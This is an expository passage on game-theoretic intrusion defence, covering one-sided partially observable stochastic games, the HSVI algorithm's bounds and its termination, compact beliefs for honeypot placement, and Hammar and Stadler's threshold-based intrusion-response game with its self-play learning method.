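A defender who plays an equilibrium strategy may gain nothing when the attacker plays badly. A defender who names each face of the coin half the time wins nothing on average, even against an attacker who always places it heads up. In the two-server game, the equilibrium defender still loses 1.5 on average against an attacker who always goes for the database, while a defender who knew the attacker did this could watch the database and lose nothing.

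Some of the attacker's mistakes benefit a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy, even if the defender does not anticipate them. Suppose the network also has an unwatched printer, and the defender loses 0.5 if it is attacked. An attacker who wastes a turn on the printer reduces the defender's loss by 1. The defender gains when the attacker chooses an action that is worse for the attacker than the alternatives, but not when the attacker chooses among equally good actions in predictable proportions.

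To exploit an attacker's habit, the defender usually has to give up some safety, but it can calculate how much. If it watches the database 80% of the time instead of 75%, its expected loss against an attacker who always targets the database falls from 1.5 to 1.2, but its worst-case expected loss rises from 1.5 to 1.6. A defender with reasonable evidence of the habit might well risk losing an extra 0.1 to save 0.3.

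Horák's method of play sometimes lets the defender exploit an attacker without that risk. Since the guarantee does not depend on the belief being accurate, a defender could replace the equilibrium belief with an estimate from past incidents and keep the full guarantee. The gain depends on how many safe plans the defender has. In matching pennies there is only one, so better information about the attacker doesn't help unless the defender accepts a weaker guarantee.

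Suppose the defender of the six-node network plants information that convinces the intruder it is more likely to guard C than B. The intruder then goes through B, and a defender who guards B stops every attack. If the intruder recognises the deception, the attack succeeds with probability 0.80. This is no worse than any other visible placement, so a defender who cannot hide its sensors loses nothing by trying deception, but one who can hide them gives up a guarantee of 0.40.

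### Approximate equilibria

In practice, the defender usually has an approximate equilibrium. Horák's algorithm stops when its lower and upper bounds on the value at the initial belief differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The defender's strategy guarantees at least the lower bound, and the attacker's strategy holds the defender to at most the upper bound. The exploitability of the pair, which is the total the players could gain by switching to best responses, is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and the defender's guarantee is at most $\varepsilon$ below the value.

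The second of these statements does not hold for every $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The expected total may be $\varepsilon$ below the value, and the attacker may be able to reduce it by another $\varepsilon$, so the defender's strategy may guarantee only the value minus $2\varepsilon$. A defender who receives a strategy from someone else should ask how much it guarantees.

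A strategy with a small $\varepsilon$ can also make large mistakes late in the game. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 100 that first occurs in the 91st stage reduces the discounted total by less than 1. If each stage lasts a minute, a strategy with $\varepsilon = 1$ could incur such a loss after an hour and a half. The defender can reduce this risk by choosing a discount factor that reflects how long it intends to use the strategy.

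### When the payoffs are not opposed

The equivalence of equilibrium and guarantee depends on one player's gain equalling the other's loss, which is rarely the case in real conflicts. A thief may sell stolen records for far less than the theft costs the victim. An arrest may be worth more to the defender than the intruder loses by a failed attempt.

Lin and colleagues prove that the usual results for zero-sum games also hold when the defender's payoff is always the attacker's payoff multiplied by the same negative number. For example, the defender might lose five pounds for every pound the attacker gains, and gain five for every pound the attacker loses. Such a game is in effect zero-sum, so the defender's payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. The defender also gets this payoff in a Stackelberg game in mixed strategies, where it commits to its probabilities first and lets the attacker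 see them.

Without that fixed ratio, the two solutions can differ. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a single route leads to a single target. The defender either monitors the route or doesn't, and the attacker either attacks or stays away. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Do not monitor | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Monitor | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

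In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker does not attack and the defender's payoff is 0. If the attacker attacked with any positive probability, the defender would want to monitor all the time, and an attacker who expected that would not attack.

Suppose the defender commits to monitoring 49% of the time and the attacker knows this. An attack yields the attacker $0.51-0.49=0.02$, which is better than staying away, so they attack. The defender's expected payoff is $0.49\times3-0.51=0.96$. By monitoring slightly too little to deter an attack, the defender attracts intruders and catches about half of them. Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

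This works only if the defender keeps its commitment. Once it knows that an attack is coming, it would rather monitor with certainty and get a payoff of 3. If the attacker suspects the defender will do this, they stay away and the defender's payoff returns to 0.

Lin and colleagues prove that commitment never leaves the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker settles ties in the defender's favour. The defender can always commit to its Nash probabilities. Every action the Nash attacker uses is then a best reply, and the one that is best for the defender gives it at least the average payoff across those actions, which is its Nash payoff. The condition on ties matters in the example because the attacker is indifferent at exactly 50% monitoring, where the defender gets 1 if the attacker attacks and 0 if the attacker stays away. A defender who cannot count on favourable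 ties can get as close to 1 as it likes without reaching it.

In some games there is also a limit on what commitment can gain. Detecting an attack improves the defender's payoff by 4 in the example, from −1 to 3, and worsens the attacker's by 2. If the ratio of these two changes, here $\lambda=2$, is the same for every target, then

$$U_D+\lambda U_A=C(a),$$

where $U_D$ and $U_A$ are the players' payoffs and $C(a)$ depends only on the attacker's action $a$. The gain from commitment is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of $C$. In the example, $C$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for staying away, so the limit is 1, which the defender can reach if ties go its way.

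#### What happens to the guarantee

A Nash equilibrium may guarantee the defender very little when the players' payoffs are not opposed. In the two-server example, the defender loses 6 from an attack on an unwatched database and 2 from an attack on an unwatched web server. Suppose this attacker wants to spread malware through the company's website, so a successful attack on the web server is worth 6 to them and a successful attack on the database only 2.

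In the Nash equilibrium, the defender has to make the attacker indifferent according to the attacker's own preferences, so it watches the database only 25% of the time. The attacker still attacks the database 25% of the time. A defender who commits to watching it 26% of the time does better, because the attacker then strictly prefers the web server. The third strategy in the table is the solution of the original zero-sum game.

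| Strategy | Time spent watching the database | Expected reward if the attacker's preferences are as assumed | Expected reward if the attacker always attacks the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Commitment | 26% | −0.52 | −4.44 |
| Zero-sum solution | 75% | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The defender has no reason to play the Nash strategy here, because it yields no more than the zero-sum solution when the defender is right about the attacker's preferences and much less when the defender is wrong. Commitment offers a gain, but it also depends on knowing those preferences. If the attacker either has the preferences the defender expects or always goes for the database, commitment does better on average than the zero-sum solution only if the defender is more than 75% sure that its expectation is correct.

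## Computing near-optimal strategies

Exact value iteration is impractical because the list of alpha-vectors it must store grows so fast. In a POMDP, each new vector comes from choosing an action and, for each possible observation, one of the old vectors to continue with. A list of $k$ vectors therefore produces $|A|\,k^{|O|}$ new ones. With two actions, two observations and one starting vector, the list grows to 2 vectors after the first round, then 8, 128 and 32,768, and about two billion after the fifth.

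A program can discard vectors that are not the highest at any belief, but Horák and colleagues note that this does not make the method efficient. One-sided games are even harder because the defender may randomise. Each new vector then corresponds to a corner of the set of solutions to a linear program, and the exact method must list every corner.

Much of this work goes into beliefs that hardly matter to a defender who starts from one particular belief. In 2004, Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an algorithm for POMDPs that improves its estimate at one belief at a time. The 2017 algorithm for one-sided games extends HSVI to a setting with an opponent.

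### A floor and a ceiling

HSVI keeps a lower bound $V_{LB}$ and an upper bound $V_{UB}$ on the value function, and stops when they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the initial belief.

At each belief, the lower bound is the maximum over a set of alpha-vectors. Each vector gives the value that some defender strategy guarantees, so the true value is at least as high. The initial vector is for a defender who picks actions uniformly at random. Because this strategy is fixed, the attacker faces a single-agent problem with no hidden state, which ordinary value iteration solves.

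The upper bound is a set of points $(b_i,y_i)$, where the value at belief $b_i$ is at most $y_i$. Because the value function is convex, the points also limit the value at the beliefs between them:

$$V_{UB}(b)=\min\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\ :\ \sum_i\lambda_i b_i=b,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1,\ \lambda_i\ge0\Big\}.$$

The upper bound $V_{UB}$ starts with one point per state, with values taken from a version of the game in which the defender sees everything. Extra information cannot hurt the defender here, so these values are at least as high as the true ones. The algorithm also lowers $V_{UB}$ wherever it is steeper than the value function can be, which the proof of termination requires.

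### Solving one stage

To improve the bounds at a belief $b$, the algorithm solves the stage game there twice, once with each bound in place of the value of the next belief. With the lower bound, the defender's problem is a linear program:

$$\max\ \sum_s b(s)\,v(s)$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and attacker action $a_2$,

$$v(s)\le\sum_{a_1}\Big[R(s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_1(a_1)+\gamma\sum_{o,s'}\hat\alpha_{a_1,o}(s')\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\Big].$$

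Here $v(s)$ is what the defender's plan guarantees from state $s$. Each attacker action in each state has its own constraint because the attacker sees the state before choosing.

The plan consists of the probabilities $\pi_1(a_1)$ and a follow-up vector for each action and observation. The guarantee contains the product of the two, which a linear program cannot handle directly. The program therefore treats the product as a single unknown, $\hat\alpha_{a_1,o}=\sum_i\lambda_i^{a_1,o}\alpha_i$, where the $\alpha_i$ are the vectors already in the list and the weights $\lambda_i^{a_1,o}$ add up to $\pi_1(a_1)$ instead of 1. The values $v(s)$ that solve the program form a new alpha-vector, which is added to the lower bound.

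The same game from the attacker's side is the dual linear program. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities $x(s,a_2)=b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$. The belief after action $a_1$ and observation $o$, multiplied by the probability of seeing $o$, is then

$$\sum_{s,a_2}x(s,a_2)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2),$$

which is linear in $x$, so the division in Bayes' rule disappears. For the upper bound, the algorithm solves this version with the formula for $V_{UB}$ built into the constraints. The result is a number $y$, and $(b,y)$ becomes a new point.

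### Following the play to the largest gap

The algorithm chooses its beliefs by simulating play from the initial belief. One such simulation is a trial, and each step of it runs as follows:

1. Solve both stage games at the current belief and update both bounds there.
2. Take the attacker's strategy from the lower-bound game and the defender's from the upper-bound game.
3. For each defender action and observation, compute the next belief, the gap between the bounds there, and how far that gap exceeds a tolerance $\rho$.
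4. Multiply each excess by the probability of that action and observation, and move to the belief with the largest product.
5. If no product is positive, end the trial and go back to the start, updating the bounds again at every belief along the way.

Each player's strategy in step 2 is optimal under the bound that flatters that player. Suppose both players use these strategies in both stage games. In the upper-bound game, the defender's strategy is optimal, so the payoff is at least the value of that game. In the lower-bound game, the attacker's strategy is optimal, so the payoff is at most the value of that game. The two games have the same immediate reward and differ only in what they assign to the next belief $b'$, so

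$$HV_{UB}(b)-HV_{LB}(b)\le\gamma\sum_{a_1,o}\Pr[a_1,o]\,\big(V_{UB}(b')-V_{LB}(b')\big).$$

After an update, the gap at a belief is at most $\gamma$ times the average gap at the beliefs that follow it under this pair of strategies. Reducing the gap at those later beliefs is therefore worthwhile in proportion to their probability.

#### Three trials by hand

In a small two-stage game, the network starts out clean and the attacker either enters or stays out. An alert then sounds with probability 0.8 if the attacker is inside and 0.2 if not, and the defender decides whether to block. The defender loses 1 by blocking when the attacker is outside and 4 by waiting when the attacker is inside. With a discount factor of 0.9, the game's value to the defender is −0.45.

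A defender who blocks half the time loses an average of 0.5 if the attacker stays out and 2 if the attacker enters. The lower bound therefore starts at $0.9\times(-2)=-1.8$. The upper bound starts at 0, because a defender who saw everything would block exactly when necessary.

| Trial | Attacker's chance of entering | Belief explored in the second stage | Lower bound at the start | Upper bound at the start |
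|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | −1.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/17 | 0.015 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The attacker always enters against the random defender, so the first trial reaches a belief of 1. The defender should block at that belief, so the update adds the vector for "always block". Once the defender has this option, the attacker's best reply is to enter only one time in 17.

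In the second trial, the belief is 0.20 after an alert and 0.015 after silence. The gap between the bounds is wider after an alert (0.80) than after silence (0.52), but silence is more than three times as likely, so the trial follows silence and adds the vector for "never block". The lower bound is now exact. The third trial follows silence again, this time to a belief of 0.20, where the upper bound is still much too high. After that update, the two bounds meet.

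### The extra margin

Silence led to a belief of 1 in the first trial, 0.015 in the second and 0.20 in the third. In a POMDP, the same actions and observations always lead to the same belief, so once the gap between the bounds is small enough at that belief, the branch needs no more work. In a game, the attacker's computed strategy changes whenever the bounds do, so the next trial may reach a slightly different belief where the gap is still too large, and in principle this could go on for ever.

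To prevent this, the algorithm demands a little more precision than it needs. A gap that occurs $t$ stages into the game counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much at the start, so in a POMDP the tolerance can grow as $\rho(t)=\varepsilon/\gamma^t$. For one-sided games, Horák and colleagues use

$$\rho(0)=\varepsilon,\qquad \rho(t+1)=\frac{\rho(t)-2\delta D}{\gamma},$$

where $\delta=(U-L)/2$ is the steepness limit of the value function and $D$ is a small distance between beliefs. If every next belief is within its tolerance, an update brings the gap at the current belief down to $\gamma\rho(t+1)=\rho(t)-2\delta D$. Each bound changes by at most $\delta D$ over a distance $D$, so the gap is at most $\rho(t)$ at every belief within that distance. One update therefore deals with a whole neighbourhood, and the attacker cannot reopen the branch by steering the belief slightly to one side.

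Termination follows from this. If $D$ is less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/2\delta$, every trial ends, because the tolerance keeps growing until it exceeds $U-L$, the largest possible gap. The belief where a trial ends must be more than $D$ away from every belief where an earlier trial ended at the same depth, since closer beliefs are already within tolerance. Only finitely many beliefs can be that far apart from each other, so eventually a trial must end at the initial belief, where the gap is then at most $\varepsilon$.

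The argument gives no useful estimate of the running time. If totals lie between −100 and 0, $\varepsilon=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, and $D=0.00025$ (half its limit), a trial can last 104 stages, compared with 90 without the margin. With two states, about 8,000 beliefs at each depth can be more than $D$ apart from one another. With hundreds of states, there are far too many for any computer to visit, so the algorithm is practical only if it can stop long before covering the space of beliefs.

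The tolerance grows because of discounting, so the proof fails for undiscounted games, where trials might never end. Tomásek et al. (2021), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games*, treat one-sided games in which rewards are not discounted before play reaches a target state. Their algorithm solves versions of the game cut off at increasing depths, and they derive a sufficient depth for any required precision.

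### What the algorithm can solve

In their 2017 experiments, Horák and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, scaled each game so that its value lay within a 100-point range, and ran the algorithm until the gap was at most 1.

The pursuit games were played on a grid three squares high, with two pursuers starting in one corner and an evader in the opposite one. Solving the game took 9 seconds on a grid three squares wide (143 states) and 3.5 hours on one six squares wide (1,299 states). Each extra column multiplied the time by about 11. An earlier algorithm designed only for pursuit games performed similarly.

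In the search games, an attacker crossed a network through two checkpoint zones while defenders moved within them. The attacker left traces that a defender could find, but the attacker could use a move to remove them. The number of states seems to be a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. The largest game, with two defenders in the first zone and one in the second, had 4,656 states and took 27 minutes, while the game with one defender in each zone had only 964 states and took 3.5 hours. Horák and colleagues explain that having a lone defender in the first zone makes the coordination problem harder.

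The patrolling games used random maps in which each pair of locations had a 25% chance of being connected. When an attack took three steps to succeed, the algorithm solved every game in under 12 minutes and was generally faster than a method built for patrolling. When an attack took four steps, some games were still unsolved after ten hours. In the hardest group, with 13 locations, the algorithm solved 60% of the games.

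A longer account appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, with a better implementation and new measurements:

| Game | 2017 | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 6 | 3.5 hours | |
| Pursuit, 3 × 7 | | 2.9 hours |
| Pursuit, 3 × 8 | | unsolved after 10 hours |
| Search, 4,656 states | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Search, 964 states | 3.5 hours | 11 minutes |
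| Patrolling, three-step attacks | under 12 minutes | 5 minutes for the largest |
| Patrolling, four-step attacks, hardest group | 60% solved (13 locations) | 70% solved (17 locations) |

The improvement is large for the difficult search game, but in pursuit it allows only about one extra column, and each column still multiplies the time by about seven. An unsolved game still gives a partial result, since the bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops. On the 3 × 8 grid, the gap was 1.245 after ten hours, so the strategies were nearly as good as required. In the unsolved patrolling games of the hardest group, the gap averaged 3.77.

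Some of the speed comes from better starting bounds. On the pursuit games, computing the initial values to within 0.025 instead of 1 made the whole run about ten times faster. Part of the reason may be that the initial strategies also determine which beliefs the early trials visit. Horák and colleagues suggest that starting bounds designed for a particular type of game could help further.

Typically, about 85% of the running time went into solving the two linear programs and removing vectors and points no longer needed for the bounds. The linear programs grow with the numbers of states, actions and observations, and with every update that adds a vector or point. On the 64-server intrusion game of Hammar and colleagues, the algorithm did not converge.

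### Compact beliefs and honeypots

In computer security the number of states grows especially fast because the state often records which machines an intruder controls. After breaking in, intruders typically move from machine to machine towards a valuable target, a tactic called lateral movement. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* models lateral movement as a one-sided game.

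The attacker starts with one machine. At each stage, they choose a route to the target from any machine they control, and the defender hides a honeypot, a decoy that detects intruders, on one of the connections. The attacker incurs a penalty for each connection they cross, and the penalty is much larger for the one with the honeypot. If the attacker avoids the honeypot, they reach the target and the game ends. Otherwise, they keep the machines they have taken so far and can choose a new route. The defender can increase the attacker's total penalty but cannot keep them out for ever.

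With 17 machines, the attacker can control 32,768 different sets of machines before reaching the target, so an ordinary belief is a list of that many probabilities, plus one for the end of the game. The compact version keeps only one probability per machine, the chance that the attacker controls it:

$$\chi_i=\sum_{I\,\ni\, i}b(I),$$

where $I$ runs over the possible sets of infected machines. This discards the connections between infections. If two machines each have a 50% chance of infection, the attacker might control both or neither, or always exactly one, and the compact belief is the same.

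The method resolves this ambiguity by letting the attacker choose, at every stage, whichever full belief is worst for the defender among those that match the probabilities. This extra choice can't help the defender, so the compact value is at most the value of the true game. The new value function is still convex, and HSVI works on it with some changes.

One change reduces the number of points needed for the upper bound. An extra infected machine never raises the attacker's cost, so an upper bound for a lightly infected network also holds for a more heavily infected one. A single point with no infections therefore gives an upper bound everywhere, replacing the $2^{17}$, or 131,072, points at the corners of the space of probabilities. Another change shrinks the linear program's representation of the attacker's strategy. Instead of a probability for each route in each state, the program uses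 a probability for each route and, for each route and machine, the joint probability that the attacker takes that route and already controls that machine.

In tests on random networks, the original algorithm was competitive on small instances, but on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory it ran out on half of the instances with 11 machines. Those instances have at most 513 states, so the number of routes also contributed to the problem. The compact version never needed more than one gigabyte, even with 17 machines.

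To measure how much accuracy the compression loses, the researchers compared the compact lower bound with the original algorithm's upper bound on 100 networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines. The largest difference was 1.0%, part of which probably came from the original algorithm's own imprecision. This is encouraging, but the comparison is possible only on networks small enough for the original algorithm, which don't need the compression. Horák acknowledges in his thesis that the compact method gives up the guarantee of a near-optimal solution. To avoid listing every route in advance, he also solves each stage game with a few actions at first, then adds each player's best reply until neither player has a better one.

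### Splitting the network into small games

If parts of a network do not affect each other, computing a strategy for each one separately can be better. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies an organisation whose servers are grouped into workflows, each of which provides a service to clients. The attacker can scan a server, guess passwords or exploit a flaw. The defender wants to keep the services running while limiting the cost of intrusions. It can move a server to another zone of the network, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down or revoke access to it.

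From the attacker's side, each server is undiscovered, discovered or compromised. Ten servers therefore have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combined states, even before counting the zones they could be in. Hammar and Stadler break the game up in three steps:

1. They treat each workflow as a separate game.
2. They divide each workflow into one game per server, and prove that best responses in these small games combine into a best response in the original.
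3. For each server, they separate the question of when to act from the question of which action to take. The timing question has a simple solution, a threshold, which is the subject of the next section.

An algorithm can then solve the small games in parallel. Hammar and Stadler let the two sides learn against each other in simulation. In their tests, the resulting strategies came close to an equilibrium, and the method clearly outperformed a leading alternative on a realistic network.

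This approach assumes that workflows are isolated from each other and that a server's alerts depend only on what is happening to that server. The isolation assumption fails if an intruder can use one service to reach another, as in the honeypot game. Both sides see the alerts, but the attacker does not see which zones the servers are in, so this is a game with public observations, like those of Horák and Bošanský, rather than a one-sided game.

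### Learning from simulated play

HSVI requires the full table of probabilities $T$. To obtain this table, Hammar and Stadler build a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the network on which they run real attacks and responses. They estimate the alert statistics from its logs, then train strategies in a much faster simulator. CSLE, the research platform with the stopping game from the opening section, generalizes this procedure. Its users fit a model to measurements from an emulated network, learn strategies in simulation, and test and refine them on the emulated network.

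A simulator can handle games whose linear programs would be too large, but it does not produce lower and upper bounds. The usual substitute is to train an attacker against the finished defence and measure the damage. If training fails to find the attacker's best reply, the defence looks safer than it is. There may be no sign that this has happened, whereas stopping HSVI too early leaves a visible gap between its bounds.

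### States that a neural network observes

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* extends HSVI to games with a continuous state, such as the positions of a car and a pedestrian. The less informed player perceives the state through a neural network, while the other player is still fully informed.

The neural network maps the continuous states to finitely many observations, which divides the state space into regions within which all states look the same to the player. The method computes these regions and replaces each alpha-vector, which would need infinitely many entries, with a piecewise constant function with finitely many pieces. It represents beliefs by weighted sample points. One example involves a pedestrian and a vehicle, and the other is a pursuit game. Finding the regions requires an exact analysis of the neural network, which probably rules out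 the large networks that real vehicles use.

### Planning for the worst of several models

The one-sided solution method is also useful when there is no attacker but the planner doubts the model. In Bovy and colleagues' endangered bird example, an imaginary opponent chooses one of several POMDPs before the decision-maker starts.

Since the opponent never acts again, the rest is an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden state includes the name of the correct model. Every strategy has an expected total under each model, and these totals form an alpha-vector. The best worst case is then the lowest point of the POMDP's value function over the beliefs the opponent can choose:

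$$\max_{\sigma}\min_i\ \operatorname{val}^{\sigma}(i)=\min_b V(b).$$

Suppose two analysts disagree about how an intrusion will unfold, and the defender has two response plans.

| | Analyst A is right | Analyst B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | −2 | −10 |
| Plan 2 | −8 | −4 |

Of the two plans used alone, Plan 2 has the better worst case, −8. If the defender picks Plan 1 with probability 1/3 and Plan 2 otherwise, its expected total is −6 whichever analyst is right. This is also the minimum of the value function, reached at the belief that gives each analyst a 50% chance of being right. A defender who simply assumed this belief would find both plans equally good, and could choose Plan 1 and end up with −10.

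Bovy and colleagues generalise this to any POMDP in which an opponent picks the starting belief from a given set, and adapt exact and point-based algorithms to solve it. The problem is easier than a full one-sided game because the opponent has no influence on the belief after that choice, so the algorithms don't need the extra margin. For the same reason, the model can represent a defender who is unsure about the rules of the game but not an attacker who reacts.

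### Dropping one-sidedness

HSVI depends heavily on convexity and on a single shared belief, but researchers have extended it to games in which both players have private information. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) note in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the leading methods for such games used linear programming or regret minimisation, in which players repeatedly adjust their strategies based on what other actions would have earned. Search with upper and lower bounds had worked only in special classes, such as one-sided games.

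Delage and colleagues define an equivalent game in which nothing is hidden and prove enough about its value function to construct upper and lower bounds. They show that their version of HSVI reaches any required precision in finite time. Each bound comes with a strategy that attains it. The one-sided algorithm instead produces value functions, and the defender needs a separate procedure to play from them safely.

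The conversion that Escudie and colleagues published in November 2025 lets them reuse point-based methods instead of inventing a new algorithm for each class of games. These methods update the value function at selected points, as HSVI does.

So one-sidedness is not necessary for a guarantee. It mainly reduces the size of the object that the algorithm has to track. In the small network that is either clean or intruded, the defender's belief consists of two numbers, however long the contest has lasted. A solver for the two-sided game works with distributions over the state and both players' histories. If each player has two actions and two possible private observations per stage, there are $2\times16^5$ combinations, or about 2.1 million, after five stages, and each further stage multiplies the number by 16.

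Many combinations may be impossible in a particular game, and a solver can merge histories whose differences don't affect the rest of the game. The faster updates that Escudie and colleagues introduced in 2026 also help with each step. But the two-sided methods need a fixed last stage, and the growth in histories means that stage must come early. The one-sided pursuit and patrolling games have no last stage, and a single trial in them can run for a hundred stages.

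## A worked case: when to respond to a suspected intrusion

General algorithms for one-sided games have to allow for every kind of decision, but if the players decide only when to act, a few numbers may be enough to describe a good strategy. In 2022 Hammar and Stadler studied such a game, in which an attacker chooses when to break into a company's network and when to leave, and the defender chooses when to use each of its countermeasures. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), they analysed the game more fully and measured how much traffic each countermeasure blocks.

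### The rules

The game has three states: no intrusion ($s=0$), an intrusion under way ($s=1$) and the end of the game ($\emptyset$). It starts with no intrusion, and the defender knows this. At each step, both players choose "stop" or "continue". The attacker's first stop begins the intrusion, and the second ends both the intrusion and the game. The defender has seven stops, each of which is a countermeasure, and must use them in a fixed order. Both players know the number $l$ of stops the defender has left.

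| Stops left | Next countermeasure | Cost if there is no intrusion | Reward during an intrusion | Chance per step that an intrusion ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Revoke user certificates | 0.29 | 2.86 | 7% |
| 6 | Block suspicious addresses | 0.33 | 3.33 | 8% |
| 5 | Drop traffic that triggers lowest-priority alerts | 0.40 | 4.00 | 10% |
| 4 | The same for the next priority up | 0.50 | 5.00 | 13% |
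| 3 | The same for the next priority up | 0.67 | 6.67 | 17% |
| 2 | The same for the highest priority | 1.00 | 10.00 | 25% |
| 1 | Block the gateway | 2.00 | 20.00 | 50% |

The costs in the table are $2/l$, the rewards $20/l$ and the chances $1/(2l)$. The defender also loses 1 for every step in which it does nothing while an intrusion continues. If the attacker withdraws, the reward for that step is 0 whatever the defender does. The discount factor is 0.99.

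The last countermeasure cuts off everyone outside the network and ends the game at once. The others only make it more likely that an intrusion will end at a later step. A defence may not take full effect until the attacker reaches a certain stage, as Hammar explains in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a revised version of the study. The defender collects the reward for acting during an intrusion even if the intrusion goes on. The 7% in the first row applies before the defender acts, so an intrusion that met no resistance would last 14 steps on average.

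At each step, the defender observes only a number $o$, the sum of that step's alerts weighted by priority. Its distribution $f(o\mid s)$ depends only on whether an intrusion is under way. The attacker is fully informed, as in any one-sided game. The defender's belief $b$ is the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender's strategy gives a probability of stopping for each combination of $b$ and the number of stops left. The attacker's strategy depends on $b$, the number of stops left and the true state.

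### Thresholds for both sides

The main theorem has three parts.

1. The game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the defender could always tell whether an intrusion was under way, there would also be an equilibrium without randomising, in which the defender would stop only during an intrusion and the attacker would never start one.
2. Against a fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response with one threshold for each number of stops left:

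$$\text{stop}\iff b\ge\alpha_l,\qquad \alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots\ge\alpha_7.$$

3. Suppose the defender's probability of stopping, $\pi_1(\text{stop}\mid b)$, never falls as the belief rises, and reaches 1 when the defender is certain of an intrusion. The attacker then has a best response with two thresholds for each $l$:

$$\text{outside: wait}\iff \pi_1(\text{stop}\mid b)\ge\beta_{0,l},$$

$$\text{inside: withdraw}\iff \pi_1(\text{stop}\mid b)\ge\beta_{1,l}.$$

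In other words, the attacker breaks in when the defender is unlikely to act and leaves when it is likely to.

In the second part, a defender with more stops left acts on weaker suspicion. A single step shows why. If an intruder is certain to stay for this step, stopping yields $20b/l-2(1-b)/l$ on average and continuing yields $-b$. Looking no further ahead, the defender should stop if

$$b>\frac{2}{22+l},$$

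which is 6.9% with seven stops left and 8.7% with one. The cost and reward of a countermeasure are both smaller when $l$ is large, but the loss from ignoring an intrusion is always 1.

These thresholds describe best responses to a known opponent. If a defender always stopped at a belief of, say, 30%, an intruder could stay while the belief was lower and withdraw in the step when it reached 30%, so the defender would never catch anyone. The strategies that Hammar and Stadler computed are therefore randomised, and the probability of stopping rises gradually with the belief.

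The second part doesn't hold for every attacker strategy, although Hammar and Stadler state it that way. Suppose the defender has one stop left and faces an intruder who stays while the belief is below 50% and withdraws once it reaches 50%. Above that point, the defender gains nothing by stopping if there is an intruder, who is leaving anyway, and loses 2 if there isn't. Waiting is better, since the defender can still use the stop later. At a belief of 40%, however, the intruder stays, and stopping yields $0.4\times20-0.6\times2=6.8$ on average. A best response stops at some beliefs below 50% and at none between 50% and certainty, so no single threshold describes it.

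The proof relies on a theorem from an earlier paper by the same researchers. According to Hammar, the attacker in that paper starts at a random time and continues until stopped. A threshold makes sense against such an attacker because a higher belief is always a stronger reason to act, which is no longer true if the attacker withdraws when the defender becomes suspicious.

### What the alerts have to be like

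The second part also needs a condition on the alerts, called total positivity of order 2. For any two counts $o<o'$,

$$f(o\mid0)\,f(o'\mid1)\ \ge\ f(o'\mid0)\,f(o\mid1).$$

The condition requires that the ratio $f(o\mid1)/f(o\mid0)$ never fall as the count rises, so a higher count is always at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower one. In the following invented example, the condition holds for a noisy intruder but not for one who is usually quiet and occasionally sets off a burst of alerts.

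| | Low count | Medium count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Noisy intruder | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Quiet intruder with bursts | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The ratios are 0.29, 1.5 and 5 for the noisy intruder and 0.86, 0.5 and 3 for the quiet one. With the quiet intruder, a medium count is therefore better evidence of an empty network than a low count.

If the condition holds, a defender who starts with a higher belief expects higher counts and ends up with a higher belief after any given count. The proof that it is best to stop above some belief and continue below it uses this ordering.

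Hammar and Stadler checked whether the alert distributions they had fitted to measurements met the condition. Almost all of the about 72 million pairs of counts satisfied it. The theorem requires every pair to satisfy it, but a few violations among rare counts would probably make little difference.

### Learning by threshold self-play

Hammar and Stadler find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP). It builds on George Brown's 1951 method of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. T-FP looks for best responses only among threshold strategies, so it has to learn just 7 numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker.

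A strict threshold is awkward to improve gradually, because a tiny change in it usually has no effect on a simulated game. T-FP therefore uses a steep but smooth curve. With threshold $\theta$, the defender stops at belief $b$ with probability

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{b\,(1-\theta)}{\theta\,(1-b)}\right)^{-20}\right]^{-1}.$$

This is 1/2 at $b=\theta$. For $\theta=0.5$, it is about 2% at a belief of 45% and 98% at 55%.

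The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Both players start with random thresholds.
2. The defender looks for a best response to the attacker's current strategy. It shifts all its thresholds at once by a small amount, each up or down at random, and simulates a game. It then simulates another game with every shift reversed. The difference between the two rewards shows roughly which way to move each threshold. The defender makes a small adjustment and repeats this 50 times.
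3. The attacker does the same against the defender's current strategy.
4. Each player adds the new thresholds to a list of all those learned so far. The player's new strategy is an equal mixture of everything on the list.
5. The algorithm estimates the exploitability of the two strategies and goes back to step 2 unless it is below 0.2.

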